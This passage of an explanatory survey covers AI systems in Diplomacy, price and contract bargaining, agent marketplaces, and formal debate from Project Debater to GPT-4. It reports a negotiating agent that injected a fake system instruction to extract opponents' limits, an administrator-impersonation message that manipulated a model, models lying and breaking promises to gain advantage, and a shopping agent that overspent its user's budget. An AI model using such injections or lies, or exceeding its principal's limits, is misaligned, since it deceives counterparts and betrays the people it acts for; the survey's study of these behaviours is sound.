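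In a separate experiment, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve its standing. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A message that posed as an administrator's command and ordered the receiver to obey succeeded 31 per cent of the time. The targets were all copies of one small language model, Mistral-Small. Few human players would obey a message just because it claimed to come from the administrator, so success with this trick would not carry over to them.

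The general models were also unreliable partners. The four models whose promises the team tracked broke between 35 and 51 per cent of them. For promises to support another player's unit, the rate was between 66 and 76 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with Cicero's, which Wongkamjan and colleagues calculated as a share of all messages. Not every broken promise was a betrayal, because the models often failed to write a valid order. Still, Cicero's messages were based on moves its planner had already chosen, whereas nothing makes an off-the-shelf model order the move it agreed to.

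Li and colleagues had small language models write replies at 1,000 moments in games played by people. The models offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people do. Fine-tuning on messages from successful human players made their style closer to that of people, but the team did not test whether it helped the models win more games.

Research on the game continued in 2026, and some of it used Diplomacy as a tool for other purposes. Lapso, Peterson and Miller (2026), in *Cognitive team models in press Diplomacy*, built agents that estimate the other players' intentions and predict when those players will join or leave a coalition. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses a variant called Welfare Diplomacy, in which players earn points for centres they do not use to support armies. The variant has no single winner, so all players can benefit from peace.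 The models tested in 2025 are now several generations old, and their scores are a poor guide to what current models could do against people.

### What a purpose-built system can achieve

Cicero weakens the objection that progress must stall because AI systems lack human practice partners. It learned about people from records of games that hobbyists had played on a website, and used self-play only to work out which positions were good. Where such records exist, a system can learn a social task without millions of live conversations. But few other kinds of negotiation have 40,000 complete transcripts, each with a list of what every party then did.

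Cicero also depended on the game's fixed rules, because its planner needs a list of possible moves, a program that computes their consequences and a score at the end. In Diplomacy, a message about Belgium has a definite meaning because only a few things can happen to Belgium. In a dispute over custody or a merger, nobody can list the moves in advance. Bakhtin and colleagues note that even within the game, Cicero reasoned about talk only in terms of the current turn's orders. It did not model how a message might affect a relationship later, and it could not deliberately use a question or an explanation to its advantage.

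Success at a social task does not prove social skill either. Good tactics and good talk both raise a player's score in Diplomacy, so a system that is much better at tactics can win while being an ordinary talker. Similarly, a machine with access to the market price of every part could get good terms from a supplier without being charming. An employer deciding whether to replace a negotiator may care only about the terms. But Cicero's victories are weak evidence that machines can talk people into things, and Wongkamjan and colleagues' measurements are some evidence against it, at least for a 2022 system.

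All of these players had sat down to negotiate, and they had to deal with Cicero because a Diplomacy player who ignores the neighbours usually loses. Players in the league also thought it was human. When Wongkamjan and colleagues told players that machines were present, people learned to identify Cicero, suspected it more often than its behaviour warranted, and lied to it more than to one another. Cicero kept winning, but it had armies as well as words, and a system that could only persuade could not have counted on winning despite that distrust.

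## Bargaining over prices and contracts

Bargaining is a cleaner test than Cicero's game of whether a machine can get what it wants by talking. Cicero could fall back on its armies when conversation failed, but a buyer and a seller haggling over a price can only talk or walk away. Bargaining is also easier to score than most social tasks. If researchers fix in advance what every possible contract is worth to each side, they can grade the outcome as soon as the talks end.

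### What counts as a good deal

The simplest measure is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. When there is one, its value to each side depends on what that side could have got without it. A seller who already has an offer of $9,000 for a car gains only $500 by selling it for $9,500. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a set of tests based on business-school exercises, put this into symbols. Let uᵢ be what a contract is worth to party i, and bᵢ what party i would get by walking away. Party i's surplus is then

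sᵢ = uᵢ − bᵢ.

The two surpluses add up to the joint value of the deal, P = s₁ + s₂, which negotiation teachers call the pie. Party i's share is sᵢ/P. Many researchers also ask each side afterwards how satisfied it is, since a supplier who feels cheated may not come back.

Suppose a retailer and a supplier have to agree on when the retailer pays and when the supplier delivers. The supplier is short of cash, so prompt payment is worth up to 80 points to it and its preferred delivery time up to 20. The retailer has plenty of cash but a small warehouse, so late payment is worth up to 20 points to it and its preferred delivery time up to 80. Either could get 30 points by dealing with someone else.

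| Contract | Supplier's points | Retailer's points | Joint value after subtracting walk-away values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both issues | 40 + 10 = 50 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 40 |
| Pay promptly, deliver when the retailer likes | 80 | 80 | 100 |

Meeting halfway leaves the two sides only 40 of the 100 points available, even though it looks fair. Even a supplier who took 60 per cent of those 40 points would gain only 24, while half of the full 100 is worth 50. When price is the only issue, the two sides have no other issue to trade against it, and every dollar one side gains comes from the other.

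To find the trade, the two sides have to learn what matters to each other. But a supplier who admits to needing cash gives the retailer a reason to demand more in return. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. In general, when a buyer and a seller keep their valuations private and may walk away, no bargaining procedure can make every worthwhile trade happen without an outside subsidy, because each side can gain by misstating what it wants. Even ideal bargainers, whether human or AI, would therefore miss some worthwhile deals.

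### Learning to bargain from people, then from the score

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt by Facebook's AI researchers to train AI on examples of bargaining. They had pairs of people divide a few books, hats and balls by typed chat. Each person had a private list of values for the items, with the whole pile worth 10 points, and a pair that failed to agree scored nothing. The team collected 5,808 conversations through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, paying 15 cents a conversation.

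A neural network first learned to imitate these people by predicting the next word of a conversation from the values and the words so far. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. There are far fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a counteroffer, so a model that picks the most likely reply tends to accept.

The second step was reinforcement learning. One copy of the model, A, held about 4,000 practice conversations with another copy, B. When a conversation ended with a score of r for A, training changed the probability of each word A had written in proportion to

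γ^(T−t) × (r − μ),

where μ is A's average score so far, t is the word's position, T is the length of the conversation and γ (gamma) is 0.95. If A usually scores 6 and this time gets 9, its last word receives a push of 3, and a word ten places earlier receives 3 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 1.8. After a score below 6, the push is negative and A becomes less likely to use those words again.

This formula does not reward good English, so a string of words that no person would write counts as a success if B responds by giving up the hats. When the team let both copies learn, their messages drifted away from human language, because each copy only had to make sense to the other. The team therefore trained B to imitate people and then kept it fixed, while A got one round of imitation training after every four rounds of training on the score. A still moved slightly away from human usage. Its perplexity, a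 measure of how badly a model predicts real human messages, rose from 5.47 to 5.86.

The team also added planning. Before each message, the model drafted 10 candidates, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the candidate with the best average score. The table compares the imitator with the version that had both the extra training and the planning. A failed negotiation counts as zero.

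| Model | Model's score and partner's score, against the imitator | Model's score and partner's score, against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 and 5.5 | 4.7 and 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With score training and planning | 8.3 and 4.2 | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57.2% |

The stronger model outscored its human partners mainly by lowering their scores. Its own average was no higher than the imitator's. People who bargained with each other averaged 6.0.

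As expected from the argument about scarce human practice partners, the model's lead shrank from four points over a simulated human to less than half a point over real people. The cause was its habit of stubbornly repeating the same demand in new words, which worked on the frozen simulated partner. People, who thought they were dealing with another person, often preferred zero points to giving in. Without being programmed to, the model did learn the familiar trick of asking for items that were worthless to it and then giving them up as a concession.

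### Tournaments between negotiating agents

Researchers have long run contests for negotiating software. ANAC, a recurring competition for purpose-built programs, has separate leagues for programs that negotiate with each other, trade on behalf of factory managers or negotiate with people. Language models made it easier to enter such contests, because anyone who can write instructions in plain words can now design a negotiator.

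Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) used this to hold a far larger, MIT-led contest, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries, including students, academics and practitioners, to write instructions for AI agents. After a practice round, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each of three exercises, which covered the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Across all rounds, 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations.

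The language model GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendly, sympathetic and understanding) and for dominance (assertive and pressing one's own interests). The team estimated how each rating related to the results, holding the other constant. Across all negotiations, warmer agents earned more points, created more joint value and left the other side more satisfied. More dominant agents claimed more value in the price negotiations but were more likely to end without a deal.

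Warm agents did better overall because they reached agreement more often. Among negotiations that ended in agreement, they earned fewer points than cold agents, and their advantage in joint value disappeared. To illustrate with invented figures, a warm agent that closes 90 per cent of its negotiations and earns 48 points per agreement averages 43.2 points per negotiation, while a cold agent that closes 75 per cent and earns 54 averages 40.5.

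The entries illustrate both styles. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose designer told it to care only about winning. Other agents kept walking away from it, so it struggled to claim value. The designer of "Therapist 2.0" told it to behave like a therapist and then use what it had learned to extract as much value as possible, and this agent did well on every measure.

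These are correlations, because the contestants chose their own styles. People who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. The AI agents themselves gave the satisfaction scores. In a separate check, such scores had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings, which is substantial, but people's ratings could still differ considerably from the agents'.

Some tactics would make no sense against a person. "Inject+Voss", one of the best agents at claiming value, sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening position to their final one. It promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". After opponents revealed their limits, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept anything worse, a question popularised by Chris Voss, a former FBI negotiator. It ranked in the bottom 12 per cent of agents for opponents'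 satisfaction.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared the way textbooks recommend. Its instructions made it work through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before each negotiation, and hide these notes from its opponent. It did this almost 400 times, while human negotiators rarely prepare this way in full, even though they know they should.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, suggests that people who bargain with an AI agent may still need to act like a human. That is plausible, but all 180,098 negotiations were between AI agents, and each was a one-off. A person who expects to meet the same supplier next year has reasons for restraint that were absent from these negotiations.

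### Agents that buy and sell for people

The competition's designers knew exactly what each contract was worth. An agent that shops for someone has to find out what that person wants, choose whom to deal with and stay within a budget.

Microsoft researchers built a simulated market to study this. In it, as Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe, language models acted for customers who wanted certain dishes and features such as parking, and for the restaurants that might supply them. A customer's gain was

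value × fit − price,

where fit was 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value was twice the average price of the dishes. For an order that usually cost $20, a complete meal at $18 produced a gain of $22, and the same meal from a restaurant without parking produced a loss of $18.

The best models came close to the highest possible total gain when given the three best-matching businesses, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, which gave speed of reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A market full of such agents would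 reward businesses for replying quickly instead of for offering good value.

Agents can also ignore their instructions. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes one that bought a $1,000 iPhone for $900 for a user who had hoped to spend $500. In the same research, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more than they would have if the agents had been evenly matched.

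Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a larger gap when people traded real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of its employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. Their agents then traded without consulting them again. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the deals as fair, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

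Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market that did not lead to real exchanges. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

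People barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku deals, rating their fairness almost identically. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Researchers often use satisfaction as a sign of a good negotiation, but here it was a poor guide to whether people had got a good price.

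Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. Instructions mattered a lot in the MIT-led competition, but contestants there spent days refining theirs, while the employees gave theirs in an interview of less than ten minutes. The short interviews also gave the agents little information about their owners, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another invented a story about moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person chatting online instead of acting as an AI agent.

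Claude did much worse when it dealt with people directly. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with instructions to make a profit. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, employees talked it into giving them many discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

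Newer models and better tools made the shop more successful. An update to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss had become rare by the end of a second phase. Claude could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, perhaps because it ran on the same model as the first agent and shared its weaknesses.

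Employees still found ways to exploit the shop. They tried to buy gold bars below the market price, and nearly got it to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which American law has banned since 1958. Anthropic suspects the cause is post-training, the further training that shapes a language model's behavior after it has learned from text. That training had rewarded Claude for being helpful, so it treated customers more like friends than the other side of a bargain.

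The marketplace agents ran on closely related models and did well, but they faced other copies of Claude, and their owners had already named their prices. In the shop, Claude faced people who enjoyed finding its weak points, and a shop open to the public would also attract some people like that.

### Language models against trained negotiators

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since superseded, against business students at the end of a negotiation course. Each side had private instructions, and the two could exchange up to six rounds of messages.

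In one exercise, students tried to sell a property to GPT-5, negotiating only over price. Across 68 sessions, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the gains from the deal and the students took the rest. Copies of GPT-5 with extra prompts to track the other side's interests and plan each round did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

In the second exercise, the students and GPT-5 negotiated a job offer with several issues, and GPT-5 used the extra prompts throughout. The students took 53.8 per cent of the pie and GPT-5 46.2 per cent, a gap that, with 40 sessions, could also be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model can compete with trained negotiators. The figures fit that conclusion, but a sample this small could easily miss a real advantage of a few points for either side.

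The two exercises differed in more than the number of issues. In the job exercise, the recruiter's role was assigned at random, and the students had just been coached on how to trade one issue for another. In the property sale, the student always sold and GPT-5 always bought, so part of GPT-5's lead may have come from the buyer's position. Zhu and colleagues' method for ranking language models against each other corrects for advantages of this kind. The lead in the property sale is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 could compete with the students on price, but weaker evidence that it was the better negotiator.

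GPT-5 was good at finding trades when it bargained with a copy of itself. In another job-offer exercise, 23 pairs of students reached 87 per cent of the highest possible joint value on average, while pairs of GPT-5 reached 96 per cent. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80 per cent, or 90 per cent with the extra prompts. Copies of one model share habits that may make it easier to agree, as the Diplomacy program DORA showed, so GPT-5 might find fewer good trades with a different partner.

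Some models also lied often. In negotiations between models, lie rates as assessed by a judging model were about 34 per cent for GPT-5.2, 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 11 per cent for Grok 4. The rate was often higher when price was the only issue, and for OpenAI's o4-mini it rose from 6 to 47 per cent. In price-only negotiations, most arguments rest on costs, deadlines and rival offers that the other side cannot check. Models that lied more did slightly better, with a gap of one standard deviation in lie rates associated with a share about 1.9 points larger.

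Other comparisons with people are less favourable to language models. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues compared human bargaining with that of four language models. The models tended to open with extreme offers and, unlike people, did not adjust to who held the stronger position. In *Strategic Tradeoffs*, 216 people and a set of language models played the same trading game with coloured chips and achieved similar total gains using different tactics.

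People may treat a machine differently because nobody on the other side loses money or takes offence. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) point out in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* that little is known about this yet. Diplomacy players lied more to the AI player Cicero than to one another once they knew that machines were present. If buyers also lie more to machines, a model's results against polite students will overstate what it can get from the public.

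### Supplier contracts at large firms

Some firms were using negotiating software before language models became common. The best-documented case is Walmart, which has more than 100,000 suppliers. About a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, according to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*. Hiring more buyers to bargain with these suppliers would have cost more than it brought in.

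Walmart tested a negotiating chatbot made by the company Pactum in a three-month pilot in Canada, which involved 89 suppliers and five Walmart buyers. The target was agreement with 20 per cent of the suppliers invited, and the chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent, according to ProcureCon Supply Chain, a trade conference, citing the Harvard Business Review article. Fortune (2021) reported that Pactum's co-founder, Martin Rand, had studied negotiation under Voss, the former FBI negotiator whose methods later inspired "Inject+Voss".

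Unlike most of the experiments above, Walmart's pilot involved real contracts with suppliers, but the task was narrow. The pilot covered goods and services that Walmart uses itself, such as shopping carts and fleet services, not the products it sells. Walmart had already approved the suppliers. Its lawyers checked the chatbot's script and the contracts it could produce, and managers decided beforehand what the chatbot could concede and what it should ask for in return. The chatbot therefore searched within a set of options that people had drawn up, something like the table of payment and delivery terms above.

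The 64 per cent is also a deal rate, so it does not measure how the gains were divided. For suppliers who would otherwise have had no negotiation, even a mediocre negotiator could have been an improvement. The pilot therefore shows that software can handle negotiations worth too little to justify a person's time, but not that it bargains as well as a skilled buyer. This result fits Frey and Osborne's later view that machines take over the most transactional relationships first.

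Such software has since spread. MIT Sloan names Maersk and Vodafone alongside Walmart as firms that use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale. MIT Supply Chain Management, drawing on more than six years of research at large companies, reports that AI has moved beyond low-value, repetitive negotiations and now helps with key purchasing decisions, though helping a buyer decide is different from settling the contract alone.

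Much of the resistance comes from the people involved. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that buyers often reject automated negotiation tools because they see negotiation as their speciality and fear for their jobs. Suppliers want to compete on more than price, and those who do not yet have the business often suspect that the automated negotiation is only meant to push down the current supplier's price. A supplier who believes this has little reason to make a serious offer, however well the software bargains.

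## Formal debate, from Project Debater to GPT-4

In a formal debate, a speaker can succeed only through words because nothing changes hands. In a negotiation, a supplier may sign a contract because it needs the money, regardless of what the software wrote. Debates are also structured somewhat like board games, since each side defends a fixed position on a stated proposition (the motion), speaks in turn and keeps to a time limit. But the rules don't determine the winner, so organisers have to ask people who won.

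### How Project Debater put a speech together

IBM, which had built the chess program Deep Blue, began work in 2012 on a system that could debate a human champion live. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) describe the result, Project Debater, in *An autonomous debating system*. They thought a single neural network was unlikely to be able to handle a whole debate, so they divided the job among four main modules.

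One module finds arguments in a collection of about 400 million newspaper articles. Software splits the articles into sentences in advance and indexes them by their words and by the people, places and concepts they mention. Given a motion, the module retrieves sentences that look like claims (short statements that take a side) or evidence (reasons to accept or reject a claim). Neural networks rank these by how likely they are to be relevant arguments, and other components work out which side each one supports. The module also looks for related ideas, so a motion about America's two-party system may lead it to arguments about multi-party systems. It collects the other side's arguments too, for rebuttal.

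The next module is a store of general arguments that people wrote or edited by hand. In *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Noam Slonim, who co-led the project, told Amer that anyone who opposes a ban on alcohol or on organ sales can warn that the ban would create a black market. The same warning would be silly in a debate about banning internet cookies, so a classifier has to judge which groups of arguments suit the motion. The store also holds quotations, analogies and ways to frame a debate.

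Before the opponent speaks, the system prepares its rebuttal by listing claims the opponent might make. It then transcribes the opponent's speech and checks which of those claims came up. If a claim came from the store, the system uses the reply that people had paired with it. If it came from the newspapers, the system looks for opposing evidence on the same concepts. Certain words, such as "harmful", can also trigger a stock reply. The system has no specific answer to a good argument that nobody anticipated.

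The last module removes repetition, groups similar arguments under themes such as poverty, and chooses the best groups. It fits them into a template that puts general arguments before the more specific ones from newspapers, and a synthetic voice reads the speech. Across 78 motions, newspaper arguments supplied about 42 per cent of the words, the store 27 per cent and stock phrases 18 per cent. Rebuttal made up only about 14 per cent, so most of what Project Debater said would have been the same against any opponent.

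### Losing the vote and winning the poll

IBM first showed Project Debater in public in June 2018, in two debates against Israeli debaters. According to the BBC's *IBM’s machine argues, pretty convincingly, with humans*, the audience thought the humans had better delivery and the machine more substance. The machine often repeated an argument in different words. Project Debater was not told the topics in advance, but IBM had a list of around 100 on which it expected a meaningful debate.

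Project Debater's main debate took place in San Francisco on 11 February 2019, before about 800 people. Its opponent was Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world university championships. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes each and a two-minute summary. Project Debater spoke in favour of subsidising preschool and cited research on poverty, crime and later success at school. Natarajan replied that the money could help the most disadvantaged more if the government spent it elsewhere, and that the subsidies were mainly a handout to the middle class.

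The host was Intelligence Squared, an American debate series. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) describes its scoring rule. The audience votes for, against or undecided before and after the debate, and the side whose share rises more wins. Both sides can gain by attracting undecided voters. For example, in a debate on whether millennials "don't stand a chance", the side in favour won because it gained 20 percentage points while its opponents gained 5.

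| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For subsidies (Project Debater) | 79% | 62% | −17 points |
| Against subsidies (Natarajan) | 13% | 30% | +17 points |

Natarajan therefore won clearly, as Synced (2019) reported. VentureBeat (2019) called the debate a draw in changing minds because 17 per cent appeared on both sides of the count, but Project Debater's side lost 17 points and Natarajan's gained them.

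However, the rule favors the side that starts with fewer supporters. Slonim and colleagues point out that Project Debater could gain at most 21 points and Natarajan 87. This limit cannot by itself explain why Project Debater lost support, but Project Debater also had far more supporters to lose. If each speaker had converted one fifth of the other's supporters, Natarajan would have gained 15.8 points and lost 2.6, a net rise of about 13. Two equally persuasive speakers could therefore have produced most of the swing, so the vote is only weak evidence that Natarajan was more persuasive.

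The audience also judged which side had better enriched their knowledge. More than half chose Project Debater and about 20 per cent chose Natarajan. Slonim told Amer that the machine had scored significantly higher than the humans on this question in almost all its debates.

These answers are compatible. A listener could learn a lot from Project Debater about the benefits of preschool, believe all of it, and still agree with Natarajan that the money would do more good elsewhere. Someone who already supported subsidies could think Project Debater gave a much better speech, yet add nothing to its score because their vote did not change. A vote on the motion measures people's final opinions, which depend on their initial opinions and what else they value. Asking who spoke better avoids that problem, but a listener may admire a speech without being persuaded by it.

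Judges can also decide the winner. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) had three professional reviewers evaluate matches between language-model systems and ten experienced human debaters, and ranked the contestants with Elo ratings, the method used in chess. Judges are easier to consult repeatedly than an audience of 800, but they assess debating skill by expert standards, and the public may respond to other qualities.

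### Ratings on 78 motions

A single debate is weak evidence of a system's general ability, so Slonim and colleagues also tested Project Debater on 78 motions. For each motion they collected up to nine opening speeches, including one by Project Debater, one by a version of GPT-2 (an early language model) that they had trained further for the task, and two by expert human debaters. Fifteen online raters read each speech without knowing its source and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech.

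Project Debater averaged about 4.1 and the GPT-2 speeches 3.2. It also outscored speeches the team assembled from arguments written or checked by people. The human experts scored slightly higher than Project Debater, and the difference was statistically significant.

The team had no other automatic system to compare with in a full debate, so they showed raters an opening speech by Project Debater, a human expert's opposing speech and Project Debater's second speech, and asked whether Project Debater's performance was decent. The average rating was at least 4 out of 5 for 50 of the 78 motions. This is a modest test, because no human debater was rated the same way and the raters read the speeches instead of hearing them.

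An analysis of a further 36 motions showed where the system failed. On a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination, it included arguments about livestock. On a motion against subsidising athletes, it focused on the damage sport does to their health and only partly addressed the subsidies. It also ran short of material on some topics, because each sentence had to pass several strict checks. The speeches on the best-rated motions totalled 1,496 words on average, compared with 793 on the worst-rated.

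IBM later offered the parts of Project Debater as separate services. *Project Debater APIs* (2021) describes how its developers used them to summarise thousands of arguments that viewers submitted to a television debate show. Viewers raised some arguments that the expert debaters had not. This use relied on the system's strength in gathering information and did not require it to persuade anyone.

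### GPT-4 with a few sentences of instructions

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested a general language model in 600 short written debates. They recruited 900 people in the United States online and paid them about $3 each. Each participant rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. They then argued for a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. Each debate had four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again.

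In half the debates, the opponent also saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a working paper on the first 820 participants, includes GPT-4's full instructions. The model had to argue an assigned side in one or two sentences per stage and, when given personal data, use them "astutely" without mentioning them.

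The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data. P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if P is below 0.05.

| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
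| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 40 per cent of people who debate a human end up at 4 or 5 on the scale of agreement with their opponent. The odds are 40/60, or 0.67. Raising them by 81.2 per cent gives 0.67 × 1.812 ≈ 1.21, which is a chance of 1.21/2.21, or about 55 per cent. If the figure is 10 per cent instead of 40, the same rise in odds takes it to about 17 per cent. The statistical model applies the same multiplier at every point on the scale and compares people who started with the same opinion.

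Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4 per cent of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. This is the same result in another form, since 1.812/(1 + 1.812) = 0.644. Suppose two people start with the same opinion, and one debates GPT-4 with personal data while the other debates a human. If only one of them ends above a given cut-off on the scale, there is a 64.4 per cent chance that it is the person who debated GPT-4. The figure excludes pairs in which both or neither passed the cut-off, so it does not mean that GPT-4 changed 64 per cent of minds or won 64 per cent of its debates.

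The average shift was small. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data moved people 0.36 points further on the five-point scale than human opponents did. In the working paper, people who debated another person moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's view on average, while those who debated GPT-4 with personal data moved 0.14 points towards it. Much of GPT-4's advantage therefore came from avoiding the hardening of opinion that tended to occur in the other debates. Salvi and colleagues suspect that opinions hardened partly because participants wrote their own case before reading their opponent's and may have persuaded themselves.

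The experiment does not establish that personal data improved GPT-4's performance. The original article reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without, at P = 0.04. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced this value to a calculation error and changed it to 0.07, which is not significant. The estimated advantage is still large, a 48.7 per cent increase in the odds, but the results are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to more than a doubling. Without personal data, GPT-4 did not significantly outperform people. Even with the data, its advantage over people was not significant on the topics they felt most strongly about.

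Other work suggests caution about personalisation, which larger experiments have since examined. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* cites earlier evidence that tailoring a single political message to demographic traits may help only a little. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used ten of the topics on which Salvi's participants had changed their minds most, and found that people who read personalised texts by GPT-4 shifted no more than people who read neutral ones. Readers could not reply, so the exchange itself may have mattered in Salvi's debates, but neither experiment tested that directly.

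The human debaters were also fairly weak. They were not trained, had only minutes to write, and often defended a view they did not hold. Arguing against their own views may not have mattered much, since GPT-4 with personal data kept a significant advantage when Salvi and colleagues counted only human opponents who argued for what they believed. But people who received personal data were at a disadvantage because they got no extra time to use it, while GPT-4 did not need any.

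About three quarters of those who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI. Participants who thought they had faced an AI moved further towards their opponent's view, whereas people who suspected a machine in the Diplomacy games trusted it less. Perhaps conceding to a machine is less embarrassing than conceding to a person, or people took good arguments as a sign of a machine. GPT-4's advantage remained when the researchers allowed for these guesses.

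### A purpose-built system against a general one

| | Project Debater, 2019 | GPT-4 in Salvi's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation for the task | Years of work on specialised modules | Short written instructions |
| Human opponent | A champion debater | Online participants |
| Whose opinion counted | Listeners who heard both sides | The opponent |
| Medium | Speech | Text |
| Did people know it was a machine? | Yes | Only after the final survey |

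The two results do not show that GPT-4 was the better debater. Project Debater's opponent, Natarajan, was far stronger than GPT-4's opponents, who had signed up for a 16-minute online task. GPT-4 also argued in writing, so it avoided Project Debater's handicap of a voice that TechTarget's *IBM's Project Debater loses debate but shows off AI prowess* called "far too monotone". But GPT-4 had to persuade its own opponent, which is probably harder than persuading a listener who has defended neither side.

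The comparison of methods is clearer. Slonim and colleagues presumed in 2021 that a single trained system could not easily take on a whole debate, and GPT-2's results supported this. Within three years, one general model could write the opening, answer the opponent and close, without a store of arguments or a list of expected claims. *InspireDebate* (2025) attributes the older design's limits to its curated knowledge and fixed rules, which made it hard to adapt.

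"An autonomous debating system" also argued that debate lies outside AI's "comfort zone", partly because a debater, unlike a chess program, cannot win with a strategy that people can't follow. This is still true of GPT-4, but it has been less of an obstacle than the paper suggested, because a model that has learned from human arguments produces ones that people can follow.

Newer debating systems reuse some of Project Debater's structure, but with language models doing the work. The system in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* divides the work among four agents that search, analyse, write and review. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes TreeDebater, which maps out likely attacks and replies before the debate, much as Project Debater listed its opponent's probable claims. In a small evaluation, people rated its debating significantly better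 than that of the systems it was compared with. Anticipating an opponent's arguments therefore still seems to help a general model, even if a team of engineers no longer has to write the replies. Neither Project Debater's stage debates nor Salvi's experiment pitted a general language model against champions, but researchers have since done so with newer systems.

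## Persuasion games that require reading the other player's mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Psychologists often test it with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and someone then moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally missed the move will predict that she will look in the basket. Persuasion takes a further step, because a child who wants Sally to open the box has to notice which fact she lacks and tell her. Project Debater and GPT-4 may not have needed that step, since a good stock argument can win a debate no matter who is listening.

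Language models have passed many such story tests since 2023, although small changes to the stories often made earlier models fail. A model can also predict another player's moves well and still choose its own badly. *Position* (2024) scores these two abilities separately in simple repeated games. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, an older model called Mistral Large 2 predicted the other player's move correctly about 90 per cent of the time, but its own moves earned clearly less than the best replies would have.

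### A game about which facts to reveal

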